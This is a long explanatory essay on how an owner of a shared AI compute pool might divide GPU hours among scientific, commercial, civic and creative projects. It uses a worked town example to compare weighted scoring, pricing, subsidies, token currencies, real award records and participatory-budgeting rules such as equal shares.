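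None of these rankings takes account of how many units each project requests. If the town keeps the first set of weights but divides each score by the units requested, the order almost reverses. The town then funds the film workshop, the flood-warning tool, the archive, the benefits assistant, the chatbot and the climate model, using 90 units. Dividing makes sense if a score measures an amount of good, as a count of lives saved does, but a score of 6.8 doesn't mean two and a half times as much good as 2.7. The method also rewards applicants who split their requests. The protein team could submit four applications for 10 units each and top the ranking if reviewers gave each one the same marks as the original.

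The town could also shrink requests, as Canada does. Under the first set of weights, the protein model scores highest and would get its whole request, the climate model would get seven-eighths, and so on down to one-eighth for the film workshop. These awards add up to about 114 units, so the town would have to cut them all by a further 12 per cent. Everyone would get something, but the workshop would receive 550 of the 5,000 GPU-hours it needs, and the benefits assistant would get a third of its hours. If the town first met every request of 10 units or fewer in full, as Canada nearly does with its floor, the creative projects would get everything they asked for.

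| Method | Scientific | Commercial | Civic | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 70 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Ranking, weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| First weights, score divided by cost | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| First weights, requests shrunk by score | 58 | 29 | 10 | 3 |
| First weights, small requests met first, the rest shrunk | 48 | 23 | 14 | 15 |

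The panel never scored artistic worth, so no set of weights can reward it. Suppose the panel adds a fourth criterion for cultural value, gives both creative projects 9 and everyone else 1, and shrinks the other weights in proportion. If the new criterion has a weight of 0.1, the same three projects win as before. At 0.25, the archive rises from seventh place to first, and the town funds it along with the protein model, the climate model, the workshop and the flood-warning tool, while the start-up and the chatbot get nothing. Adding the criterion lets creative work compete, but the town still has to decide how much culture counts. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.25 takes 30 units from the start-up. The archive, the workshop and the flood-warning tool get 25 of those units in total, and 5 go unused.

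### Commensuration bias

Many panels set no weights and let each reviewer combine the criteria privately. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, calls the conversion of unlike criteria into one number "commensuration". Lee warns that reviewers may weight criteria idiosyncratically, or differently for applicants of different races, but is most concerned with cases where a community's usual weighting defeats the community's own aims.

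Lee's example is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research that wants creative discoveries. Its reviewers score innovation and approach (the soundness of the methods) separately, then decide how to weigh the criteria in an overall score. An analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010 found that one extra point for approach moved the overall score nearly five times as much as one extra point for innovation. Giving approach more weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since a novel project with unsound methods may teach nobody anything, but Lee considers this pattern bias because a funder that exists to advance knowledge needs to give novelty enough weight. Applicants who notice the pattern also play down what is new in their proposals.

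A fixed formula stops reviewers from weighting the criteria in their own way, but it can't correct the scores they give on each criterion. *NIH Peer Review* found that differences between racial groups in overall scores were already present in the criterion scores, so a fixed formula would have produced the same disparity.

Lee's remedies include dropping criteria, as the Alliance did with scientific excellence, and adding new ones. A funder can also keep the marks separate and set aside some awards for projects that excel on a criterion reviewers tend to neglect. Funding a larger share of applications may also help. Lee cites a comparison of Norwegian grant programmes in which reviewers gave novelty more consideration when more proposals could win. If compute panels behave the same way, a shortage of hours will favour safe projects by more than the arithmetic suggests.

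### Learning the weights from reviewers

Good weights are hard to write down. The organisers of the 2013 AAAI conference on AI wanted to accept exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored at least 5 out of 6 on one criterion and above 1 on the others. A clearly written but boring paper could qualify, and many reviewers ignored the instruction. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) describe this failure in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* and propose inferring the weights from reviewers' behaviour.

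Each review supplies a set of marks, *x*, and an overall score, *y*. The method looks for one function, *f*, that turns marks into overall scores for everybody. It assumes only that higher marks never lower the overall score, so *f* can be more flexible than a weighted sum. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest total disagreement with the reviewers:

minimise the sum of |*y* − *f*(*x*)| over all reviews

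The learned function then replaces each reviewer's overall score with *f*(*x*).

How disagreement is measured matters because squaring the gaps, for example, would give extreme reviewers more influence. Noothigattu and colleagues considered a large family of measures and asked which had three properties. If all reviewers agree on a paper's overall score, *f* should return that score. If one paper's overall scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as high as another's at every position, *f* should not rank it lower. No reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to their own view by exaggerating. They proved that, within the family, only the sum of absolute gaps has all three properties.

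When the reviewers agree on every mark and differ only in how they combine them, the method returns the median overall score. If three reviewers give the flood-warning tool 5, 6 and 9 overall, its new score is 6. It would still be 6 if the third reviewer raised the 9 to a 10.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. It chose 79.2 per cent of the papers the conference had accepted, so about a fifth of the places would have gone to different papers. The result doesn't show that the replacements were better, because nobody has an independent measure of a paper's worth.

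The organisers of AAAI 2022 adopted the approach. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) challenged several of its assumptions in *No Agreement Without Loss*. Among other negative results, they found a trade-off between some of the desired properties and how well the method captures what most reviewers agree on.

A learned function can also help check reviewers without replacing their scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) defines a review's commensuration bias as the gap between its overall score and the score that *f* gives to the same marks. Conference organisers have alerted the people supervising reviews where this gap is large.

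Unlike Lee's, this definition measures how far one reviewer departs from the community, so a community that consistently neglects novelty would show no bias. Similarly, a function learned from the reviews of a town panel of seven scientists and one theatre director would mostly reproduce the scientists' weighting and flag the director as the outlier. Learning the weights therefore makes most sense where reviewers share a purpose and differ mainly through inconsistency. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) offers some evidence about such a setting. It fitted one function for all evaluators and a separate function for each type of evaluator, and the single function fitted about as well. But those evaluators were all judging the quality of reviews, whereas the town's reviewers would be judging medicine, retail and film.

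A deeper objection comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, uses that theory to argue that reviewers of grant proposals often cannot avoid commensuration bias. The criteria take the place of voters, and each gives its own ranking of the applications. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A composite score avoids Arrow's result by assuming that one point means the same amount under every criterion. The town has no grounds for assuming this about research merit and public benefit.

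### Price as the scale

Money is the most familiar common scale. An owner could auction the hours, and the price would replace the weights. The auction would rank applicants by the most they would pay, which economists call their willingness to pay, without needing a panel.

Canadian researchers pay nothing for GPU time, so they lose little by asking for too much. A price would give them a reason to test their code first and ask for only what they need. Charging for compute also encourages applicants to use what they know about their own projects and reviewers don't, such as whether an older chip would be good enough.

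Ranking by price favours applicants who can charge the people they help. A chatbot developer can pass on the cost of compute to the retailers who buy the chatbot, but the makers of a public good such as a flood warning cannot pass it on. Ranking by price also favours wealthier applicants. A bid of $15,000 may be a small expense for a software firm but a youth group's whole budget, so equal bids don't show that the two value the compute hours equally.

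The example pool has no bids, but the marks for economic return are a rough guide to them. If bids per hour followed those marks, the start-up and the chatbot would together take 50 units and the protein model 40. The climate model and the benefits assistant would be too large for the last 10 units, and the flood-warning tool and the archive would tie for them. The film workshop would come last.

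### Subsidies and vouchers

Governments often lower prices with a subsidy. When India opened its IndiaAI computing portal in 2025, it offered to pay up to 40 per cent of the price of GPU time for eligible users. Such a discount helps people who can nearly afford compute. At $3 per GPU-hour, the film workshop's 5,000 hours would cost $15,000, and the workshop would still have to pay $9,000 after a 40 per cent subsidy. The start-up, which wants 30,000 hours, would save $36,000.

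If the pool is fixed and the highest bidders win, giving every bidder the same percentage subsidy does not change who wins. Suppose the workshop can spend 50 cents per GPU-hour and the chatbot firm $3. If the town pays 40 per cent of each bid, the workshop can bid 83 cents and the firm $5, so the firm still wins. The workshop could match the firm's original $3 only if the town covered 83 per cent of its price and gave the firm no subsidy. A town that sets different subsidies for film and retail is choosing an exchange rate between them, just as it does when it sets weights.

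If the owner fixes a low price instead of holding an auction, more people want hours than can have them, and someone still has to choose among them. Vouchers for free compute create the same problem. According to Refdesk's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*, Canada's AI Compute Access Fund awarded $66 million to 44 companies in May 2026, an average of $1.5 million each, and the minister described the fund as oversubscribed.

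The Alliance values a GPU-unit-year at $1,167, based on what its machines cost to buy and run, so all the GPU time it awarded in 2025 was worth about $16 million. Market prices would give a higher figure, so the comparison with the companies' $66 million is loose. The government settled how much companies and academics would each get when it set up two separate schemes, so no reviewer had to compare a company's chatbot with a professor's galaxy model.

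### Bidding with an artificial currency

An owner can give applicants a special currency that buys only compute, which keeps some benefits of a price without favouring the rich. Computing centres already use simpler internal prices. NeSI's *What Is an Allocation?* lists prices for New Zealand's research computers, including 162 units for an hour on an H100 and 36 for an hour on an older A100. A project's spending affects its place in the queue.

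Administrators set these prices, since nobody bids, and setting them takes considerable judgement. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* defines a GPU unit that weights two measures of a chip's speed at 40 per cent each and its memory at 20 per cent, so the quantity the Alliance divides is itself a composite score. Canada treats an H100 as worth about three A100s, while New Zealand's prices make it worth four and a half.

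Until 2005, Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 American food banks, offered them truckloads in turn. It then gave each food bank an artificial currency called shares, giving more to those that served more poor people, and let them bid for the loads they wanted. A food bank with plenty of bread could save its shares for peanut butter.

The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, measured its effects in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more food by weight per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimated that the new division raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds.

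A compute pool could gain in similar ways. The archive might bid for old chips in a quiet month, while a team with a deadline might bid heavily for H100s in March. But the food banks share one purpose, and Feeding America can estimate how many poor people each one serves, so the currency only has to help them choose between foods. The town's applicants have different purposes, and a head count can't be used to decide how many tokens a protein model should get for each token given to an archive.

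The outcome therefore depends mostly on how the town first distributes the tokens. If each kind of use gets 25 tokens and a unit costs one token, the creative projects can buy all 15 units they want and save 10 tokens for next year. If the town instead distributes 100 tokens in proportion to what each kind requested, the creative projects get about 9, so they can buy the film workshop's hours but not the archive's. Bidding would help each group spend its tokens well, but the town would need another way to judge which distribution was fair.

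### Why an owner might still want one scale

A fixed formula keeps an owner's choices consistent. When the town chose without weights, the protein model lost its place to the flood-warning tool because its own mark for economic return went up. That can't happen under any composite score with fixed weights. Fixed weights also prevent value leakage between the spring and autumn panels, as long as both panels use the same ones.

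A formula is also consistent in what it omits. A panel that overlooks culture one year may consider it the next, but a formula with no criterion for culture leaves out the film workshop every time. An owner who uses a formula for several years therefore needs to check which applicants keep losing, and the records of real pools make that possible.

Weights also make the trade-offs between criteria visible. With the first set, a point of research merit is worth two and a half points of public benefit, and any resident can object to that rate. Reviewers who combine criteria in their heads make trade-offs too, but residents can't see them. Scores can also mislead, because a 6.4 looks more exact than the judgements behind it. In Canada, the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 determines whether an applicant gets anything, and other reviewers could easily have put the same project on the other side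 of that line.

Lastly, applicants can check a score. The climate team could ask why its research merit was 8 instead of 9, add up its own total and challenge an error. This protects applicants from favouritism, which is a strong reason for a public body to publish its formula. Canada's list of GPU factors has no weights, so it provides only part of that protection.

Applicants who know the formula will also tailor their applications to it. Under the first set of weights, the film workshop does best by describing itself as training for the media industry, and the archive by calling itself a linguistics dataset. Either claim might be true and might win the hours. If the workshop's claim did, the owner would have funded a creative project for reasons that have little to do with why its organisers wanted to run it, and later reviewers could fairly ask how many graduates had found jobs.

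## Which uses win and lose in award records

A list of awards can show that creative projects received no hours, but not why. Theatre groups may not have wanted compute, they may have sent in poor plans, or their good plans may have lost because the panel judged them on criteria that suit protein models. Only the last case is crowding out, and it is the only one where a different method of comparison would help. The owner might do better to advertise the pool if few groups applied, or to help applicants write their plans if the plans were poor.

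### Telling crowding out from low demand

An owner can tell these explanations apart by collecting five figures for each kind of use: its share of eligible applicants, applications, hours requested and hours awarded, and its success rate when people who know that kind of work judge the applications.

Suppose the town ranks its eight applications with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before, and also asks specialists in each field whether that field's applications are good enough to fund. The specialists approve all but the retail chatbot and the youth film workshop.

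| Kind of use | Applications | Units requested | Units requested by approved applications | Units awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Commercial | 2 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Civic | 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Creative | 2 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The approved applications need 135 units, so a town with 100 could meet about 74 per cent of the total. The ranking met all the approved scientific and commercial requests and none of the civic and creative ones. Civic and creative groups sent in half the applications, so low demand can't explain this. A weak plan explains why the workshop lost, but not why the archive, the benefits assistant and the flood-warning tool did.

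One round of awards proves little. If each approved application had an even chance of getting hours, both civic projects would lose one time in four. If the town approved two civic projects a year, all six would lose over three years only one time in 64, so luck would be a poor explanation if that happened.

It is fairer to compare the hours a kind of use received with the hours it requested than with an equal split. Creative projects made a quarter of the applications but asked for only 9 per cent of the units, so receiving 9 per cent of the hours would not suggest neglect. Requests can also mislead. Canadian applicants tend to ask for more GPU time than they use, and a field that habitually asked for double what it used would look badly treated whenever the owner halved its requests.

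The specialists' verdict is the least reliable of the five figures, because theatre specialists may approve nearly every theatre project to win hours for their field. The town could require every panel to approve the same share of projects, but that assumes the fields are equally strong, which is part of what the town is trying to find out.

### Applicants who never appear

The share of eligible applicants is the hardest figure to collect, because nobody keeps a register of people who could use compute but haven't asked for it. Without that share, crowding out may not appear in the other figures at all. If the town's creative groups lose this year and don't apply next year, next year's record will contain no creative applications or awards, just as it would if nobody had wanted hours for creative work.

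In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line in a Dutch grant programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. The two groups were of almost equal merit, but over the next eight years the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for later grants. The study followed individual researchers, but a field whose members keep losing would probably shrink for the same reason.

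Owners can also reduce recorded demand by changing the rules. In 2024 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada raised its minimum request size, mainly to cut the number of applications. Applications fell from 707 to 670, which the Alliance attributes to the new minimum. Researchers with small projects presumably needed as much compute as before, but they no longer appeared in the count.

An owner could estimate the missing demand by asking refused applicants whether they plan to apply again and by counting abandoned applications. A town could phone its theatre groups.

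### INCITE's awards by discipline

The US Department of Energy (DOE) publishes a short description of most awards under INCITE, its main programme for dividing time on its largest supercomputers. INCITE gives out 60 per cent of the time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and on Aurora and Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Many of its projects are physical simulations with little or no AI, but they run on the same kinds of chip as AI work. INCITE measures awards in node-hours. A node is one of the many computers in a supercomputer and holds several GPUs.

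According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, 143 proposals for 2026 asked for more than 141 million node-hours. OLCF announced 75 awards, so a little over half succeeded. The following totals come from adding up 75 of the project descriptions that INCITE published.

| Discipline | Projects | Node-hours (millions) | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 25 | 28.1 | 40% |
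| Materials science | 12 | 11.8 | 17% |
| Biology and medicine | 15 | 10.1 | 15% |
| Engineering | 11 | 8.7 | 12% |
| Chemistry | 7 | 4.9 | 7% |
| Computer science | 2 | 3.3 | 5% |
| Earth science | 2 | 2.4 | 3% |
| Fusion | 1 | 0.2 | under 1% |

The totals are rough, because a node-hour on Aurora provides much more computing than one on the older Polaris. The earth science row is also too low. INCITE's document lists 78 projects, slightly more than OLCF announced, and at least two of the three missing from the table seem to belong in that row. One simulates extreme weather and received 210,000 node-hours on Polaris. The leader of another previously led a flood-modelling project that ALCF, Argonne's supercomputing facility, listed under earth science.

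Physics had a third of the projects and 40 per cent of the hours, while biology and medicine had a fifth of the projects and 15 per cent of the hours. The average physics award was 1.1 million node-hours, against 0.7 million in biology. INCITE may favour physicists, or physicists may ask for more. Choosing between these explanations would require the number of proposals and the hours requested in each discipline, but OLCF's announcement gives only the totals for all disciplines. The 75 projects received about 49 per cent of the hours that all 143 proposals requested.

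Universities and research institutes lead 45 of the 75 projects and hold 54 per cent of the hours. DOE's own national laboratories lead 24 and hold 38 per cent. Companies lead four: the bank JPMorgan Chase, the engine maker GE Aerospace, and two fusion energy firms, General Atomics and Type One Energy. Together they hold 5 per cent. Companies benefit from more of the hours than that, because Boeing, AstraZeneca and others are partners in projects that someone else leads. It can be unclear who leads a project. INCITE lists one drug-discovery project under a Sorbonne University professor, while OLCF lists it under a scientist at Qubit Pharmaceuticals.

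Several projects serve purposes the town would call civic. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has 750,000 node-hours to simulate large earthquakes on the San Andreas and other faults, and will put the results in an open database. Another Berkeley team is training a language model on the health records of millions of American veterans, partly to identify patients at high risk of suicide. In both cases, as with NAIRR's wildfire drones, the applicants were researchers.

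No project in the table belongs to the arts, the humanities or the social sciences. The American Museum of Natural History won 400,000 node-hours, but its project is a study of magnetic fields in galaxies.

We can probably infer little about ranking from this absence. ExecutiveGov (2025), a trade publication, reported that INCITE usually awards 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on Aurora or Frontier, and 100,000 to 250,000 on Polaris. The smallest award in the table, for a study of bubbles in turbulent liquids, is 64,000 node-hours on Polaris. Each Polaris node has four GPUs, so this is 256,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times the town's whole pool. A theatre archive would have no use for so much. But INCITE may have turned down larger humanities projects, or nobody may have proposed any because the programme invites applications in fields such as astrophysics and chemistry.

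### Awards in Canada, the United States and Britain

Of these pools, Canada's comes closest to having the figures for a full test. A separate committee judges each group of fields, so the Alliance knows how many applications each committee received, how those applications scored, and how many hours they requested and were awarded. Its report on the 2025 competition breaks the results down by machine and by year but not by committee. A table by committee would show whether humanities projects with good scores receive as large a share of the hours they request as physics projects with similar scores.

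Individual awards partly show which uses win and lose. In 2023 the Alliance supported at least 70 "platforms and portals", which are shared databases and websites that serve other researchers. Thirteen of these came from departments of music, literature, languages, philosophy, education and similar subjects. Only one of the thirteen, a McGill University project for searching musical scores, received any GPU time, and it got 5 GPU-years. Of the other 57 platforms, 13 received GPU time.

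A difference in needs explains the gap at least as well as crowding out does. Most of the thirteen received cloud servers or storage, which is what a website needs. The Ukrainian Folklife Archive at the University of Alberta, which closely resembles the town's theatre archive, received 100 terabytes of storage and no processors. Awards don't show whether the archive asked for GPUs and was refused, but that seems unlikely because it mainly needed storage. Its needs may have changed since, because applicants planned these projects at about the time ChatGPT appeared, when tools for transcribing and searching recordings were not as good as they are now.

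In the United States, NSF's anniversary account of NAIRR gives no totals by field or type of user. *NAIRR pilot statistics and opportunities* (Hart, 2025) presents some statistics to show the pilot's progress. According to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the subjects of the first awards included language model safety, data privacy, permafrost, aquatic science, medical images and farm pests. DOE hoped that the pilot would also reach non-profit organisations and small businesses. Counts of their applications and awards would show whether it has.

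Britain has published detailed rules for its large research calls, but the pages announcing the calls don't list the winners, and no breakdown by field seems to be public. For now, the rules are the best evidence of which uses can win.

### Uses that the rules exclude

A use that the rules exclude gets no compute. Strictly speaking, this isn't crowding out, because the use is never compared with others. Changing the weights in a composite score would not help, so the owner would have to change the rules.

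The UK government's *AI open access call* of 2026 offers up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and names six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The list omits culture, public services and climate science, so the town's climate team would have to present its model as AI for scientific discovery. That area is broad, covering new algorithms, software tools and the early development of AI products. A firm could fit a product into it more easily than a theatre could fit an archive, because applicants must also promise credible research outcomes.

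The priority areas affect an application twice. Officials first check that it falls within the call's remit, and reviewers then assess how well it matches a priority area. An archive that passed the first check by stressing its speech technology would therefore still be at a disadvantage in review.

The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) covered nearly the same subjects as the 2026 call, but it offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours. The 2026 call accepts requests for 50,000 to 1.4 million. More small projects can now apply, though 50,000 GPU-hours is still half the town's pool.

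Other British routes accept smaller requests or different users. UKRI, the public body that funds most British research, runs the Gateway route for newcomers. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the Rapid Access route, which serves small and medium-sized organisations. Start-ups that the state's Sovereign AI fund invests in can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

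| Route | Intended users | Purpose | GPU-hours per project | Town applicants that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any field UKRI covers | First use and testing | Up to 10,000 | Flood-warning tool, archive, film workshop |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations | AI products before launch | Up to 20,000 | Retail chatbot, perhaps the benefits assistant |
| Open access call | Universities, firms, public bodies and others | Six priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | None at their present size |
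| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the fund backs | Economic growth and security | Up to 1 million | Factory-inspection start-up, if the fund invests |

Firms have two routes of their own, but a council or an arts group has to apply through one meant for researchers or product developers. UKRI's remit includes the arts and humanities, so a university linguist could apply to Gateway on the archive's behalf. The archive's request for 10,000 hours would just fit within its limit. The film workshop would have to present itself as a research project.

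Some mid-sized projects also fit neither program. The protein model needs 40,000 hours and the climate model 30,000, which is too much for Gateway and too little for the open call. Their teams would have to accept a quarter or a third of the hours, or find a reason to ask for more than they need.

Time limits are a particular problem for civic services. Gateway and Rapid Access projects must use their hours within three months, so a benefits-advice assistant would have to close for the rest of the year. Even on the open call, where projects last six or twelve months, officials may pause a user's access when a high-priority project or an urgent national need arises. A pause is worse for someone facing eviction, who can't wait for advice, than for a scientist, who can usually reschedule a training run.

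On the open call, businesses and other non-academic organisations doing applied work must also cover part of a project's costs from their own funds, even though the hours are free. Universities are exempt. For a small organisation, the compute can make up at most 70 per cent of eligible costs in industrial research and 45 per cent in experimental development. If officials valued an hour at $3, the smallest award would be worth $150,000, and a small charity would have to show at least $64,000 of other spending for industrial research or $183,000 for experimental development. Software development and staff training count towards this, so a firm with programmers on its payroll may meet the condition without new money, but a volunteer-run archive probably couldn't.

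These conditions exist because subsidy law limits how much the state can give to organisations that compete in a market. That limit is reasonable for a chatbot company and much less so for a charity that sells nothing, but the same percentages apply to both.

Canada's rules are simpler and exclude more. Only faculty members may lead an application, so only the town's two scientific teams could enter, and only if professors led them. The Alliance accepts in its principles that important research can need little compute, but its minimum request keeps small projects out of the competition.

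Few artists would have trouble with NAIRR's obligation to publish. Community groups would find it harder to meet the requirement to apply through an eligible organisation, which often means finding a university partner. INCITE is open to researchers anywhere in the world but excludes projects that are too small. All these programmes admit some civic and creative work when a researcher takes it up as a research question, but a group without a research partner usually cannot apply.

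### Interdisciplinary and novel proposals

Some applications lose because they don't fit within one field. The dialect archive combines speech technology, linguistics and heritage work. In Canada its team would have to choose one of the ten committees, and INCITE also divides its reviewers into panels by discipline. Speech engineers might find the archive's methods routine, while historians might struggle to judge whether it needs 10,000 GPU-hours.

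The best evidence on such proposals comes from research grants, where reviewers also judge plans rather than results. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to a large Australian grant programme over five years. They measured how far apart a proposal's fields were in the official classification of research, so combining genetics with biochemistry counted as less interdisciplinary than combining genetics with history. The further apart the fields were, the less likely the proposal was to be funded. This held after they allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

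That result fits a bias against interdisciplinary work, but it would also appear if such proposals were weaker on average. Joining two distant fields is difficult, and a team may know little about one of them. Bromham and colleagues had no measure of quality apart from the funding decisions, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers' behaviour more directly in an experiment, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 expert evaluators, so that differences between evaluators couldn't come from their choice of proposals, and collected 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise.

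The second finding matters for the test of crowding out. If specialists are hard on work they know well, a theatre panel might reject projects that outsiders would have passed, and the town would mistake strict judging for weak applications. Specialists could also favour their own field, so an owner would do well to have two panels judge some applications before relying on the approval rates.

Other studies found that novelty helps. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its references combined journals that authors rarely cite together. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Novel manuscripts that also built on conventional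 work did better still.

The disagreement may arise because journal editors read about an unusual experiment after it has worked, while funders have to decide before anyone knows whether it will. Applications for compute also propose work that hasn't been done yet, so the grant studies are the closer comparison.

Interdisciplinary researchers may also catch up over time. *Interdisciplinary Researchers Attain Better Long-Term Funding Performance* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) used records of 44,419 grants from Britain's seven research councils between 2006 and 2018 to match researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary group's papers had less impact at first, but in the long run the group won more grants and more money. The records cover only people who had won grants, so they omit researchers who failed early and gave up, just as a compute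 pool's figures omit discouraged applicants.

A compute owner has one advantage over a grant funder, because running a small part of an AI project is often enough to show whether the whole will work. The archive could transcribe twenty recordings with a few hundred GPU-hours and let a panel read the transcripts. Reviewers would then have some finished work to look at before they scored a novel plan.

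## Residents voting on projects

A town could let its residents, who own the pool, choose the projects. They don't need an exchange rate between research merit and public benefit, because each resident only has to decide which projects to support. The town still needs a rule for turning votes into awards. On the ballots in the example pool, the most common rule gives the civic and creative projects nothing, while a newer one gives them every hour they asked for.

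### From an idea to a ballot

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, trace it to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and report that it has spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions. Polish law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5 per cent of its annual budget this way, according to Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*.

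Cambridge, Massachusetts, follows the usual steps. The City of Cambridge's *PB Cycle 11* reports that between August and October 2024, residents submitted over 1,300 ideas for spending $1 million. Volunteers researched the ideas until January and developed proposals from them, and 10,110 residents aged 12 or over voted in March 2025. In the current cycle, the city plans to put 20 staff-approved proposals on the ballot. Most ideas therefore drop out before the vote, although volunteers can merge similar ones.

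Ballots vary from city to city. Voters in Krakow give three, two and one points to three different projects, those in Częstochowa spread 10 points however they like, and those in Wrocław choose one local and one citywide project. Faliszewski and colleagues found signs that people submit fewer small, cheap projects where voters can choose only one project. That would matter to the town, whose two creative projects are among its smallest. In the example pool, residents tick every project they support.

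### The greedy rule

Most cities count votes by the greedy rule. They fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and skip any that no longer fits the budget. This ranks all the projects on one list, by votes instead of scores. In the example pool, the protein model (S1), the climate model (S2) and the factory-inspection start-up (C1) have 60 supporters each and together need exactly 100 units. The town funds all three, and the 40 residents who support civic or creative projects get nothing they voted for.

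One argument for the greedy rule is that it comes within one project of the highest possible total satisfaction, if a resident's satisfaction is the amount spent on projects that resident supports. In the example pool, 60 residents each see 100 units spent on projects they support, for a total of 6,000, and no other division gives a higher total. But the same 60 people decide every award. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, call this a "tyranny of the largest minority", because the winning group needn't be a majority. In their example, a city of 400,000 people has four districts, and everyone votes for projects in their own district. The largest district has 120,000 residents and takes the whole budget.

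Some cities change the ballot rather than the way votes are counted. In knapsack voting, each voter picks a set of projects that fits the budget. Flanigan and Volić report that these voters often choose cheaper projects than voters who may pick a fixed number. In the example pool, the same three projects would win. The twenty residents who support the retail chatbot as well as the three winners would have to drop one of the four to stay within 100 units. Whichever they dropped, each winner would keep at least 40 votes, and no civic or creative project has more than 25.

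### The method of equal shares

The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among voters, and each voter's share can go only to projects that voter supports. These shares exist only in the calculation. In the example pool, each of the 100 residents starts with one unit, and the count has three steps.

1. For each project, find the smallest payment *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) that would cover its cost if every supporter paid it. A supporter who has less than *ρ* left pays whatever remains. If *bᵢ* is what resident *i* has left, then:

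   sum of min(*bᵢ*, *ρ*) over the project's supporters = the project's cost

2. Fund the project with the lowest *ρ*, and subtract the payments from its supporters' accounts.
3. Repeat until no project's supporters have enough left to pay for it.

| Round | Project funded | Cost (units) | Supporters | Each supporter pays | Each has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 Youth film workshop | 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
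| 2 | V2 Flood-warning tool | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | S2 Climate model | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | C1 Factory-inspection start-up | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | V1 Benefits-advice assistant | 15 | 25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6 | A1 Dialect theatre archive | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0 |

The climate model and the start-up tie in the third round, but both win in either order. The protein model, the largest science project, initially requires 0.67 units per supporter, the same as the archive. It loses because it requires 40 units in total and its 60 supporters have only 30 left between them by the end of the third round. The chatbot also loses, because it requires 20 units and its 20 supporters have 10 left. The pool is split 30, 30, 25 and 15 among scientific, commercial, civic and creative uses.

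Equal shares protects groups whose members support the same projects. If a group's combined share of the budget would cover a set of projects that every member supports, at least one member must see as many of their chosen projects win as the set contains. Peters and colleagues call this property extended justified representation. The 25 residents who support the two civic projects hold 25 units, exactly what those projects need. They support nothing else, so both projects must win, however the other 75 residents vote. If the archive needed 20 units instead of 10, its 15 supporters couldn't cover it, however much they valued the recordings.

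The method therefore uses only how many residents support a project and how many units it needs, not how good the project is. A large group never has to agree that a small group's project is worth having, which is the method's main attraction when goods have no common measure. The drawback is that a valuable project with few supporters still loses.

### How much the result depends on cost

A town has to decide how to measure residents' satisfaction. The calculation above treats every winning project a resident supports as equally satisfying, whatever its size. Many researchers instead assume that a project satisfies its supporters in proportion to its cost. Equal shares then picks the project with the lowest payment per unit of cost, which in the first round is the affordable one with the most votes.

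In the example pool, that leaves the protein model, the climate model and the start-up tied at the start. If the tie goes to the protein model, its supporters use 40 of their 60 units and don't have enough left for either of the others. The civic and creative projects still win, and 20 units remain. The town could give those to the chatbot, the only remaining project that fits. Science would then get 40 units and commerce 20, and the civic and creative projects would still get 25 and 15.

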